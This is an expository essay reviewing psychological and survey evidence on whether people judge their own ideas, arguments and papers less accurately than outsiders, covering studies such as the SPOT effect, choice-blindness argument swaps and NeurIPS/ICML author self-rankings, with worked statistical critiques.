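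In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst (2023) points out a limit to all these defences. On standard Bayesian assumptions, someone's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold after seeing the evidence. The suspicious supporter obeys this rule while she doesn't know what the studies will find, because two unfavourable results would lower her confidence. But if an experimenter tells her she is about to read one study on each side, and she foresees that this will make her more confident, she should already be more confident. Polarisation that people can predict is therefore irrational on these assumptions, whatever they believe about the sources. Dorst thinks that people do polarise predictably and that we should drop the assumptions.

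Psychologists have also tried to use personality to tell whether people reject unwelcome claims because of their motives or their strong prior beliefs. If people do it to protect their feelings, those with low self-esteem should do it more. If they do it because their beliefs are already firm, the intellectually humble should do it less. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, using true and false statements about politics and COVID-19 vaccines. Myside bias explained a good deal of who believed false statements, but none of the 15 traits measured was reliably linked to that bias, so the results don't favour either explanation.

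### How much people revise

People may revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers call this *conservatism*, meaning that a person's new belief falls between her old one and the one she would reach by applying Bayes' rule. This is what usually happened in the experiments with coloured chips. Noor and Yang, citing the economist Benjamin's 2019 review of the laboratory evidence, describe conservatism as a notably robust finding, although experimenters have also found exceptions.

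Conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, differs from confirmation bias because it applies to evidence for a belief as well as evidence against it. Someone who is slow to give up a bad idea for this reason will also gain too little confidence from evidence for a good one.

Distrust makes the two harder to tell apart. Suppose that all the studies the woman reads are sound, but she gives each only an even chance of being so. A favourable result raises her belief from 80% to 90% when it should have reached 97%, and an unfavourable result lowers it to 63% when it should have fallen to 31%. Her distrust therefore weakens the effect of unfavourable results much more than that of favourable ones. If the claims she holds at 80% are true 80% of the time, 74% of the studies will be favourable, and after reading one her belief will average about 83%. If she trusted the studies as much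 as they deserved, it would average 80%. Noor and Yang prove that people who underrate a source's accuracy generally drift in this way, as long as the evidence still moves them in the right direction. The owner of an idea who was too suspicious of her critics would therefore become overconfident, even if she had made an honest mistake about them and had no wish to be right.

People seem to distrust what experimenters tell them. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the description they had of how the evidence arose, and one by Saeed, also from 2026, in which people revised less when they saw something that was unlikely whether or not the claim was true. Suppose one meter reading appears 60% of the time if a claim is true and 30% if it is false, and another appears 6% and 3% of the time. Both readings are twice as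 likely if the claim is true, so both should raise a 50% belief to 67%. But suppose there is an even chance that the meter is broken, and that a broken meter shows either reading 20% of the time. Then the common reading should raise the belief to about 62%, and the rare one to only about 53%, because a rare reading suggests a broken meter. Evidence against a firm belief is usually surprising, so a careful person will often doubt the source of the evidence before doubting the belief.

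Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, explain weak revision as a trade-off. In their model, a person weighs how useful a new belief would be against how far it is from her present one. Simulated people who give a lot of weight to that distance show confirmation bias and polarisation. They mention a scientist who retracts a cherished hypothesis as someone who really loses something by changing her mind. The simulations involve no human data, so they show only that such a trade-off could produce the familiar patterns. Even if resisting change is worthwhile for the scientist, it doesn't make her belief more accurate.

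In about 2011, psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale, and they often failed to get the same results. McDiarmid and colleagues, in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), asked research psychologists how strongly they believed in particular effects before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their minds by about as much as they had predicted, but by less than a Bayesian who trusted the replications would have. McDiarmid and colleagues found no sign that psychologists became more critical of a replication when this would have protected their existing beliefs, or that those personally invested in an effect revised their beliefs less.

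This study is probably the best evidence here about people and their own ideas, since its participants had careers at stake and the replications were real. As in the laboratory experiments, people followed the evidence but not far enough. The study doesn't show whether people are worse judges of their own ideas than others are, because it did not compare the discoverers of an effect with equally informed colleagues. A psychologist can be invested in an effect she didn't discover because she teaches it or has built on it. Nobody in the capital punishment or video game experiments had come up with the idea in question.

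A comparison between owners and others would also have to measure revision by the change in each person's odds. Suppose a discoverer is 90% sure of her effect and falls to 70% after a failed replication, while a colleague goes from 60% to 45%. Her odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of nearly four. His have fallen from 1.5 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, a factor of less than two. She treated the replication as much stronger evidence than he did, although she looks more stubborn because she still believes in the effect and he no longer does.

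## Whether an idea is judged differently because it is one's own

Some psychologists have looked for an ownership effect by telling people that an idea is theirs when they never thought of it, and others by presenting people's own writing as someone else's. Results from both methods suggest that people judge ideas and writing less critically when they believe they are their own. But the label alone seems to have a small effect, and the experiment with the most striking results also changed something besides the label.

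### Calling a theory someone's own

In *The SPOT Effect* (short for "spontaneous preference for own theories"), Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017) made the link between a person and a theory as weak as they could. Participants imagined a planet with two species, the Niffites and the Luppites. Some imagined that they had a theory that the Niffites preyed on the Luppites, and others that somebody called Alex had it. They then read seven facts, one at a time, and rated after each one how likely the theory was to be true. Jarrett (2017) explains in *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias* that the first few facts mildly favoured the theory (Niffites are bigger) and the last few counted strongly against it (observers have seen Luppites eating dead Niffites).

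People gave a theory a higher chance of being true when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as belonging to someone called Alex. In the second experiment, the comparison group read about a theory that belonged to nobody, and the owners still rated it higher. This suggests that people were probably favouring their own theory rather than distrusting Alex's. The result was the same online and in lecture rooms, and with different names for the creatures in the theory.

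The effect was small. In *Introducing the SPOT effect*, Improbable Research (2016) quotes the paper's effect sizes, which ranged from *d* = 0.23 to 0.34 across the three experiments. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen owner would rate the theory higher than a randomly chosen non-owner 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Everyone read the same facts, so the owners had no private knowledge to justify their higher ratings. This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of whether calling a theory someone's own changes how they judge it. But only the owners were asked to imagine having a theory, which is close to imagining that you believe it, so some of them may have been playing the part the experimenters gave them.

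It is also unclear how much the owners resisted the evidence. Jarrett describes them as persisting more stubbornly as the facts turned against the theory. But if an owner's confidence in the theory falls from 70% to 30% while everybody else's falls from 65% to 25%, she has responded to the facts about as much as they have, and just started higher. The gap would have to widen as the bad news arrived to show that she was discounting it.

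Gregg and colleagues explain the effect by supposing that people think well of themselves and expect good theories to be true, so they expect their own theories to be true. If so, the people who flatter themselves most should show the strongest effect. The third experiment did not find this on any of four measures of *self-enhancement*, the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light. According to Jarrett, narcissists were no more biased than others, and neither were people who claimed to recognise words that don't exist. Gregg and colleagues suggest that the preference may be a distinct bias. Alternatively, the experiment may have had too few participants to detect the link. Each person saw the theory under only one label, so the researchers could not measure any individual's bias. They could only test whether the gap between the groups was larger among narcissists, which takes far more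 people than detecting the gap itself.

No other team seems to have published a replication, so the evidence on mere labelling comes mostly from one group's three experiments.

De Dreu and van Knippenberg (2005) studied a less artificial kind of ownership in *The possessive self as a barrier to conflict resolution*. They propose that people in a dispute quickly come to see their arguments as part of themselves, and so take an objection as an attack. In four studies, people valued arguments and beliefs more when these were associated with themselves. When they met or expected opposition, they became more competitive, retaliated, thought worse of the other person and moved further apart in their opinions.

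These effects were weaker in people who had a clear sense of who they were or expected to have to justify how they reached their judgement. The second finding is useful because an investor or manager can ask someone to explain how she assessed her idea. But the studies mainly concern how people value arguments and behave in a dispute, and someone who values her argument more than her opponent does may be right about it.

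### Disguising someone's own argument

The reverse method doesn't ask anyone to pretend. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave people their own arguments and said that someone else had written them. Mercier was one of the researchers, and the experiment tests his and Sperber's claim that people are lazy when they produce arguments but demanding when they listen to other people's.

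It went as follows:

1. Each participant solved five logic problems that left one premise unstated. She picked one of five answers to each and wrote down her reason.
2. The experimenters then showed her the five problems again. Each came with a reminder of her answer, and with a different answer and an explanation that they attributed to another participant. She could change her answer if she wished.
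3. For four of the problems the reminder was truthful. The "other participant's" answer was the right one if she had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if she had been right. The experimenters had written the explanations themselves.
4. For the remaining problem they swapped the two. They told her that she had given an answer she had not given, which was the right one if she had been wrong and the most common wrong one if she had been right. They presented her real answer, with the reason she had written a few minutes before, as the other participant's.
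5. At the end they described the trick and asked whether she had noticed it.

The trick relies on *choice blindness*. In earlier experiments, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and then defended the opposite of what they had said.

Trouche and colleagues ran the experiment twice. When they analysed the swapped problem, they left out people who had noticed the trick and a few who picked a third answer.

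| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own disguised argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |

People rejected more than half of the arguments they had thought good enough to write down minutes earlier, and rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

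The first experiment didn't measure how critical people had been while writing. They may have picked an answer by intuition and never really examined it, or examined it and found it sound. So the second experiment added a first round in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds before the disguised round.

### How much better people judged in disguise

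The published percentages imply that, of the 86 people in the second experiment who missed the swap, 46 had the right answer at first and 40 had a wrong one. After writing their arguments, 11 of the 46 (24%) gave up the right answer and 8 of the 40 (20%) gave up a wrong one, though only two of those eight switched to the right answer. If keeping a right answer or dropping a wrong one counts as a correct judgement, 43 of the 86 (35 + 8, or 50%) judged correctly.

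When the argument was disguised, 21 people accepted a right answer and 34 rejected a wrong one, so 55 of 86 (64%) judged correctly. In the first experiment, 68 of 108 (63%) did.

Part of this improvement comes from the swap itself. Most of the people who didn't notice it had first answered wrongly, and the experimenters attributed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong. People who ignored the argument and kept the answer attributed to them would therefore have been right 57% of the time in the second experiment and 59% in the first. Reading the arguments added only about 7 points in the second experiment and 4 in the first.

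A fairer measure averages the share of right answers people kept and the share of wrong answers they dropped. Anyone who accepts or rejects everything then scores 50%.

| | Right answers kept | Wrong answers dropped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the argument, experiment 2 | 76% | 20% | 48% |
| Judging it in disguise, experiment 2 | 57% | 69% | 63% |
| Judging it in disguise, experiment 1 | 59% | 66% | 62% |
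| Rejecting every disguised argument | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When their arguments were disguised, people became modestly able to tell their good ones from their bad ones, which they couldn't do before. They also became much harsher, which accounts for most of the change in the second column, and they rejected more of their right answers. At these rates, the disguise leads to more correct verdicts only if fewer than about 72% of the answers are right, so someone whose ideas are mostly good would judge them less accurately by being this strict. That threshold is rough because the numbers of people are small.

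These figures leave out about half of the participants, who said they had noticed the swap. Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it. In the first experiment 64% of them did, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly, and in the second it was 61% and 30%. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article in Discover magazine, points out that a sceptic could conclude that the remaining participants weren't paying much attention.

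Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people who hadn't read the arguments would have rejected good and bad ones equally often. Trouche and colleagues also note that only 32% of those who claimed to have noticed the trick in the first experiment, and 40% in the second, could say which problem the experimenters had altered, so the study probably excluded some people who had been fooled. These exclusions don't fully explain the poor performance while writing. Across all participants in the second experiment, 13% of those with a right answer changed it and 17% of those with a wrong answer did, so the average rate of correct decisions was 52%. Still, the disguised round leaves out people who remembered their own reasoning well enough to recognise it, and they may be the best judges of their own ideas.

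### Ownership or disagreement

The disguise changed both the supposed author of the argument and the answer the participant believed she had given, so the argument now opposed her own view. She might have been strict because she thought a stranger wrote it, or because she disagreed with it.

Trouche and colleagues lean towards disagreement as the explanation. They say that people examine an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever made it, and more thoroughly when they disagree. They cite a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, who found that when people agreed with an argument's conclusion, they were more likely to call the argument valid and worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. On this account, people are lax about their own ideas because they agree with them. A friend who loves the inventor's device would be just as lax, and the inventor would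 be strict about her own old arguments once she had changed her mind. Mercier and Sperber also expect the speaker's identity to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how they judge it for a given amount of effort.

The rounds also differed in how much help the participant had. In the disguised round she saw two competing answers, one of which was always right. While writing her argument, she had only her own answer and the list of options. Trouche and colleagues checked whether a second look at a problem was enough to improve people's answers. The extra round in their second experiment gave everyone a second look, and the answers did not improve. But they did not test whether a participant who knew an argument was hers would judge it better with the rival answer beside it. If she would, people could overcome their laziness by considering an objection, and they could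 assess that objection themselves.

A later paper avoids arguments altogether and uses plain numbers. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. They then showed each person her estimate beside one from "another participant" and let her revise. On one or two questions they secretly swapped the two, so that her real estimate appeared as the advice and a different number appeared as hers. The measure was

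weight of advice = |final answer − own first answer| / |advice − own first answer|

where "own first answer" means the number she believed was hers. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she split the difference and 1 that she adopted it. Suppose she had said 65 years, and the experimenters told her that she had said 76 and that somebody else had said 65. At the average weight for swapped questions in the first experiment, 0.39, she would settle on about 72.

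| Experiment | Weight given to ordinary advice | Weight given to her own estimate, shown as advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She sees an arbitrary number as her own | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. She sees her answer to another question as her own | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. As in 2, but with 1 subtracted from both numbers | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. As in 3, but answering as fast as possible | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In all four experiments, people who missed the swap stayed closer to the number labelled as their own, which they had never given for that country, than to the one they had given. People find a statement more believable when they have met it before, and in the first experiment only the "advice" was familiar, so the experimenters changed the design. When both numbers were equally familiar, the label had a stronger effect. Answering quickly didn't weaken the effect, which suggests that people don't favour "their" number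 only because they have had time to think of reasons for it.

These experiments separate the label from the content, since the label was on the wrong number. They don't separate ownership from disagreement, because the advice always differed from the number a participant took to be hers. Trusting one's earlier answer can also be sensible, since someone who hears that she said 76 may assume she had some reason for it, whereas she knows nothing about the stranger. Still, the preference made people's answers less accurate. On the ordinary questions, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used the CIA's figures as the "other participant's" answers, and people moved only about a fifth of the way towards them, though they had no way of knowing that the figures were correct.

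An older experiment by Harvey and Harries, which the 2018 paper describes, comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. Participants combined forecasts from four advisers. One of these forecasts was either the participant's own or a stranger's, and the researchers independently varied whether they labelled it as the participant's or a stranger's. Participants gave it less weight when it both came from a stranger and was labelled as a stranger's, and equal weight in the other three combinations. Believing that a stranger's forecast was their own was therefore enough to make participants give it more weight. Their own forecast kept its weight even when it was labelled as a stranger's, presumably because they still agreed with it.

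Vanity doesn't seem to explain this preference, just as it didn't explain the preference for theories about aliens. Soll and Mannes found that people overrated their own ability compared with their advisers' but still favoured their own estimates after the researchers allowed for this. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people weighed others' opinions largely without bias if they had not yet formed one of their own. This suggests a simple precaution for an outsider, who should look at the evidence and the other reviewers' opinions before committing himself, because after that he too has an opinion to defend.

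### Testing a guess that belongs to someone else

To find out whether people test another person's hypothesis differently in the 2-4-6 task, Cowley and Byrne invented a participant called Peter. In their second experiment, 16 people read that Peter's hypothesis was "even numbers ascending in twos", and another 16 read that this was *their* hypothesis. Nobody in either group knew the real rule, which was any ascending numbers. Cowley-Cunningham (2015) explains in a fuller account, *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, that both groups received the hypothesis ready-made to rule out any effect of personal investment. Like Gregg's participants, the people in the second group had not come up with the idea that was labelled as theirs.

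| | Peter's guess | "Your" guess |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tests, as a share of all tests | 46% | 25% |
| Negative tests that the person expected to refute the guess | 32% | 7% |
| People who gave up the guess | 62% (10 of 16) | 25% (4 of 16) |

The difference between 32% and 7% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.307). The evidence for a difference in giving up the guess is stronger, but weaker than Cowley and Byrne's reported *p* = 0.016 suggests. That value matches a test that counts only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions gives about 0.03, and Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.07.

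The guess was wrong, so giving it up was right, and here the label seems to have made people less accurate. But the experiment never tested a correct guess, so a person who distrusts whatever Peter says would have done well without being any better at telling good guesses from bad. Trouche and colleagues' logic problems are more informative in this respect because they included both right and wrong answers.

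In Cowley and Byrne's first experiment, knowing the real rule made more difference than the label did in their second. All 64 participants, in four groups of 16, tested a guess of Peter's, and two of the groups had the poor guess about even numbers. Those who knew the real rule aimed 90% of their tests at refuting that guess with a negative test, compared with 22% for those who didn't. No participant owned the guess, so this 68-point difference came from knowledge alone. The label made a difference of 25 points, which was not significant. Its true effect could be a good deal smaller, because the two groups who tested Peter's poor guess without knowing the rule, one in each experiment, differed by 10 points (22% and 32%) on much the same task.

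A critic who successfully refutes someone else's idea may have succeeded because she knew more, so her success is weak evidence that outsiders judge ideas better. A teacher, for example, can easily refute a pupil's wrong answer because she knows the right one, and the pupil could refute it too if he knew what she knows.

In another experiment by Cowley-Cunningham, 32 students read that the poor guess was their own, and half of them also read that an opponent was testing it. Negative tests made up 62% of the total in the group with an opponent, compared with 21% in the other group. But the students expected most of these tests to support their guess, and in both groups only 8% of all tests were negative tests that students expected to refute it. The extra negative tests were still useful because they could refute the guess regardless of what the students expected. Competition may therefore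 improve how people test their own ideas without making them less attached to those ideas.

None of these experiments compared people who thought of a guess with people they gave it to. The closest is a 1993 rule-discovery study by Kareev and Halberstadt, which Cowley and Byrne cite as evidence that people can see the value of a refuting test when someone else devises it. That evidence concerns who devised the test, so it leaves open whether people treat a hypothesis differently when it is their own.

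### What experiment would settle it

The missing comparison is easier to see if ownership and agreement are set out separately.

| | The argument supports the answer she thinks she gave | It opposes that answer |
|---|---|---|
| **She thinks she wrote it** | An owner judging her current argument | An owner judging an argument she has since abandoned |
| **She thinks someone else wrote it** | An outsider who agrees | An outsider who disagrees (the disguise) |

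Trouche and colleagues compared how people judged arguments they knew were their own with how they judged arguments they thought came from someone who disagreed with them, so authorship and agreement changed together. A better experiment would also test the other two combinations. For one of them, the researchers could return a participant's own argument and say that it came from someone who had chosen the same answer. Suppose participants dropped 20% of their wrong answers when they knew the argument was theirs, 20% when they thought an ally had written it and 69% when they thought an opponent had. Ownership would then have no effect, and outsiders would be better judges only if they disagreed. If the figure for the ally was also near 69%, participants would be lax because the argument was their own.

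Every condition should include the rival answer, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that harsh judgment isn't mistaken for accurate judgment. The experiment would also need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.3. With 16 in each group, as Cowley and Byrne had, an effect would have to be about *d* = 1 to be detected as reliably.

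Even this design would work only for ideas that people barely remember having. Trouche and colleagues' participants had spent only a few minutes on a logic problem, yet about half said they had recognised the trick. An inventor would recognise her own device at once, so no researcher could convince her that a stranger had built it. Disguise is therefore less useful for studying how people judge ideas they know well and care about.

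## Who is more accurate, the owner or the outsider

To find out whether owners or outsiders judge an idea more accurately, researchers can ask both about it without disguising anything, wait for the outcome and score their answers. Few have done this, and the results depend on the task. Owners gave much more accurate probabilities than outsiders for their own answers to some general knowledge questions, but they were no more accurate about treatments they had chosen. Scientists greatly overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance, but had a fair idea of which of their papers was best.

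### Psychiatrists, nurses and Oscar winners

Institutions usually have somebody check a decision before acting on it, partly because they assume that someone who didn't make it can judge it more accurately. In *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, Koehler and Harvey (1997) tried to reconcile two earlier experiments that had given opposite answers about whether this is true.

In an experiment Harvey and Ayton published in 1990, one participant played a psychiatrist who chose treatments for simulated patients, and another played a nurse who watched. After each choice, both estimated the probability that the treatment would work. The nurses' estimates were less overconfident and better calibrated than the psychiatrists'.

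Koehler found in 1994 that people can judge their own answers more accurately than outsiders do. He asked people open-ended questions, such as which film was most likely to win the Oscar for Best Picture, and had outsiders judge the answers. The outsiders were more confident in an answer than the person who had given it. On a large set of general knowledge questions, the owners were better calibrated than the outsiders, and their confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

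Koehler and Harvey think there are two causes. One is that people know different things. An owner picks the option that looks best to her, and it may look best because she has overestimated it. Suppose a psychiatrist has to choose between two treatments that each have a 50% chance of working, and her estimate for each is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. She takes the one with the higher estimate, so she will be 60% confident in her choice three times in four and 40% confident otherwise, which averages 55%. A nurse whose errors are unrelated to hers will average 50% for the same treatment. The psychiatrist is more optimistic, even though she never favoured a treatment because it was hers. People are usually overconfident on hard tasks, so the nurse's lower estimates should be better calibrated. But the nurse knows no more than the psychiatrist about which treatments will work, so their resolution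 should be about the same.

The other cause makes owners *less* confident. Someone who has just come up with an answer has usually thought of several others, and they are still on her mind, whereas an outsider sees only the answer. This idea comes from *support theory*, in which people compare the evidence they can find for an answer with the evidence they can find for its alternatives:

judged probability = support for the answer / (support for the answer + support for the alternatives)

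People give alternatives more support when they name them than when they lump them together. Suppose the owner's answer is Chad, and both she and an outsider give it a support of 4. If the outsider gives "some other country" a support of 4, he will be 50% confident. The owner remembers considering Niger (3) and Mali (2) and gives everything else 2, so her confidence is 4/11, or about 36%. When Chad is wrong, the right answer will often be Niger or Mali, so her doubts should improve her resolution as well as her calibration.

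### Countries, dates and treatments

Koehler and Harvey then ran three experiments in which outsiders judged the owners' own answers. In the first, owners identified 60 countries from their outline, area, population, literacy rate and hemisphere. In the second, they dated 100 historical events, and a computer drew an interval around each date. Some participants gave the probability that the interval contained the right year. In the third, owners treated eight simulated patients for ten months each, prescribing lithium or an antidepressant to bring a "happiness index" into a narrow range.

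| | Countries | Dates | Treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' success rate | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Owners' average confidence | 38% | 43% | 60% |
| Outsiders' average confidence | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| Owners' Brier score | 0.115 | 0.227 | 0.292 |
| Outsiders' Brier score | 0.208 | 0.270 | 0.278 |
| Brier score for always stating the owner's success rate | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last row is the uncertainty part of the Brier score, which follows from the other published figures.

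The owners were clearly better judges of their answers about countries. When a separate group of owners wrote down all 60 answers before rating any of them, the difference was even larger (0.109 against 0.242). With dates, the owners still had the better Brier score, but the difference in confidence shrank from 12 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. With treatments, the owners were 7 points more confident than the outsiders, much as Harvey and Ayton had found. The difference in Brier scores was small and not significant, so the outsiders' lower confidence didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

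Only the owners in the country task did better than someone who knew only the success rate. Everyone else did worse, so the date and treatment experiments mostly compare bad forecasters with one another. The outsiders' average confidence was close to 50% in all three tasks, though only about a quarter to a third of the answers were right. They may have said "about half" because they had little idea whether the answers were right.

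The evidence that owners normally benefit from remembering alternatives is mixed. In Koehler's earlier work, owners became more confident than outsiders when everybody chose from the same short list, as one would expect if this were true. An unrelated task between answering and rating also raised the owners' confidence to the outsiders' level, presumably because they had forgotten the alternatives. But in the 1997 experiments a delay made no difference. Asking some outsiders to write down an alternative answer should have lowered their confidence, but it didn't (52% against 50% with countries).

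Koehler and Harvey suspect that the owners' answers influenced the alternatives outsiders came up with. When outsiders wrote down their own dates, they were more accurate than the owners, missing by 126 years on average compared with 155. But their dates were only 82 years from the owners' on average, whereas two owners who hadn't seen each other's answers differed by 167. An outsider who overlooks this influence will treat his agreement with the owner as independent support for her answer.

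He could avoid the problem by writing down his own answer before he sees hers. That would have a drawback too, because people who have already formed an opinion tend to give other people's opinions too little weight.

The tasks differed in many ways besides the kind of answer, so Koehler and Harvey call their comparison across experiments speculative. In the treatment task, for example, participants had some control over the outcome and learned the result after each decision, and the owners may have felt that a doctor ought to sound confident. The owners were also students and other volunteers who had held their ideas for only moments and had nothing to lose if they were wrong.

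### Judging one's own circus act

In 2016 the management scholar Justin Berg published a study in which 339 circus professionals, some who created acts and others who managed them, forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. He compared their forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. The creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than the managers did, but they had no such advantage in judging their own acts.

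This is better evidence for an ownership effect than Koehler and Harvey's experiments, because the same creators judged acts both as owners and as outsiders. Their skill at judging novel acts seems not to have helped them judge their own. The result doesn't show that they judged their own acts less accurately than managers did. Other creators were the best judges of novel acts, so a manager may be the wrong outsider to take over a decision from the person who had the idea.

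Berg also ran a laboratory experiment, which suggested that creators do better because their role is to both come up with ideas and evaluate them, while a manager's is only to evaluate. If so, managers might become better judges by thinking of ideas themselves before assessing anyone else's.

### Scientists' forecasts of their papers' chances

In *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which reviews full papers. Before reviews came out, they asked the researchers for the probability that NeurIPS would accept each paper, and told them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years.

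Researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS gave 9,907 estimates of their papers' chance of acceptance. The median was 70% and the mean 67.7%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of papers. More than one estimate in twenty was 100%. Estimates up to about 35% were well calibrated, but above that a higher estimate did not mean a better chance of acceptance.

Rastogi and colleagues report average Brier scores of 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. Authors whom the conference had invited to review scored 0.36, and those it had invited to supervise reviewers scored 0.33, so reviewing experience seems to have helped a little. An author who gave the survey's 21% for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

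This is a striking failure, but it doesn't show that owners are worse judges than other people, because nobody asked outsiders to read the papers and predict whether the conference would accept them. Outsiders might have been overconfident too. Those in Koehler and Harvey's experiments were about 50% confident in answers that were mostly wrong, and a colleague who had just read a decent paper might well have given it a 60% chance of acceptance. Rastogi and colleagues also warn that authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, although they had been assured this would not happen.

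The authors were also predicting what reviewers would decide, so an author could judge her paper's quality correctly and still predict the wrong decision. NeurIPS sent a tenth of that year's papers to two separate committees, and the two committees disagreed about 23% of those papers.

### Whether authors know which of their papers is best

Authors did much better when they had to compare their own papers. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time.

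That is better than a coin toss, and it may be about as much as anyone could expect. If the papers that went to two committees were typical, a committee would accept about 55% of the papers that the other had accepted and 15% of those it had rejected. Given one paper of each kind, a second committee would agree with the first about 70% of the time if it tossed a coin whenever it accepted or rejected both. It could do better by comparing the papers' scores instead. Co-authors ranking the same two papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time, so the owners of a joint paper often judge it differently.

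However, the author's ranking adds little to a forecast of acceptance beyond what the conference's acceptance rate provides. If the conference accepts 25.8% of papers and the author's preference is right 66% of the time when only one of her two papers gets in, her preferred paper has about a 32% chance and the other about 20%. Using those probabilities instead of 25.8% for both papers would improve the Brier score only from 0.191 to 0.188.

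Acceptance depends on reviewers, so researchers have also used citations, which come from many more outsiders over a longer time. In 2023, the organisers of ICML, another large machine learning conference, let researchers survey its authors right after the submission deadline. In the survey, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers by perceived quality. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, a preprint, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) counted the papers' citations over 16 months. They found usable records for 797 authors.

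The table covers the 280 authors who had at least two accepted papers. For each author, Su and colleagues compared the papers she ranked highest and lowest, then those with the highest and lowest review scores.

| How the two papers were chosen | Average citations, higher paper | Average citations, lower paper | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's ranking | 27.36 | 13.82 | 0.009 |
| Reviewers' final scores | 25.58 | 17.64 | 0.13 |
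| Reviewers' scores before authors replied | 23.62 | 18.18 | 0.30 |

Authors' favourite papers collected about twice as many citations as the papers they ranked last. The ratio was about the same among authors with several rejected papers, at 12.41 citations to 6.36.

This evidence measures how well authors rank their papers, but not whether they overrate them, because overrating every paper equally wouldn't change the ranking. The NeurIPS authors seem to have been much like the inventor who overrated her five devices but ranked them well.

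The ranking also doesn't show how an author's paper compares with somebody else's, which is what a conference has to decide. The NeurIPS forecasts suggest that authors would be little help with this, since confident authors' papers were hardly more likely to be accepted than those of less confident authors.

### Whether the authors beat the reviewers

The preprint's conclusion that authors predicted citations better than reviewers did rests largely on the *p* values. Among accepted papers, the difference in citations was statistically significant when papers were sorted by the authors' ranking (*p* = 0.009) but not by the reviewers' scores (*p* = 0.13). But two equally good methods can easily produce those two *p* values. To show that authors were better, the researchers would have to test whether the difference in citations was larger with the authors' ranking than with the reviewers' scores.

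The gap is 13.5 citations for the authors' rankings and 7.9 for the final review scores, a difference of 5.6. The *p* values imply that each gap has a standard error of about 5.2. If the gaps were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.4, larger than the difference itself. But the gaps involve many of the same papers, so they aren't independent, and a proper test would calculate both gaps for each author and compare them.

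One paper may account for the whole difference. It had 979 citations, far more than any other. Its authors ranked it first, but its final review score of 5 was the lowest of their papers. It adds 3.5 citations to the average of any group of 280 papers in which it appears once, so it raised the average for both the authors' favourites and the papers reviewers liked least. Without the pair that includes it, the gap would be about 10 citations for the authors' rankings and 11 for the review scores, assuming the papers it was paired with had few citations.

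The published version of the study, *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It used a test that depends on the order of the differences rather than their size, so one very large value matters much less. The authors' rankings and the final review scores were now both significant for accepted papers (*p* = 0.0060 and 0.0067). The average for the authors' favourites changed slightly, to 27.64.

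The evidence that authors judged better than reviewers is stronger for rejected papers. In the preprint, the gap was about 6 citations for the authors' rankings and less than 1 for the final review scores. That difference is about two standard errors if the gaps were independent, and in the published version neither kind of review score was significant. The preprint suggests that reviewers may not bother to distinguish between papers they have already decided to reject. Authors have a reason to care which of their rejected papers is worth resubmitting.

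Su and colleagues also tested predictions on papers they had held back, using either the authors' rankings or the final review scores to pick the quarter most likely to be heavily cited. Of the papers picked by ranking, 31.8% were heavily cited, compared with 30.7% of those picked by score and about 25% expected by chance. For accepted papers alone, the figure for rankings was 26.1%, hardly better than chance. So both signals are weak for any single paper, even though the averages differ by a factor of two.

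Authors did seem good at spotting the rare highly cited paper. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first, while only 14 had the best initial review score among at least one author's papers. But five of the 22 had an author who ranked them last, and a paper with many authors has a higher chance that one of them will rank it first.

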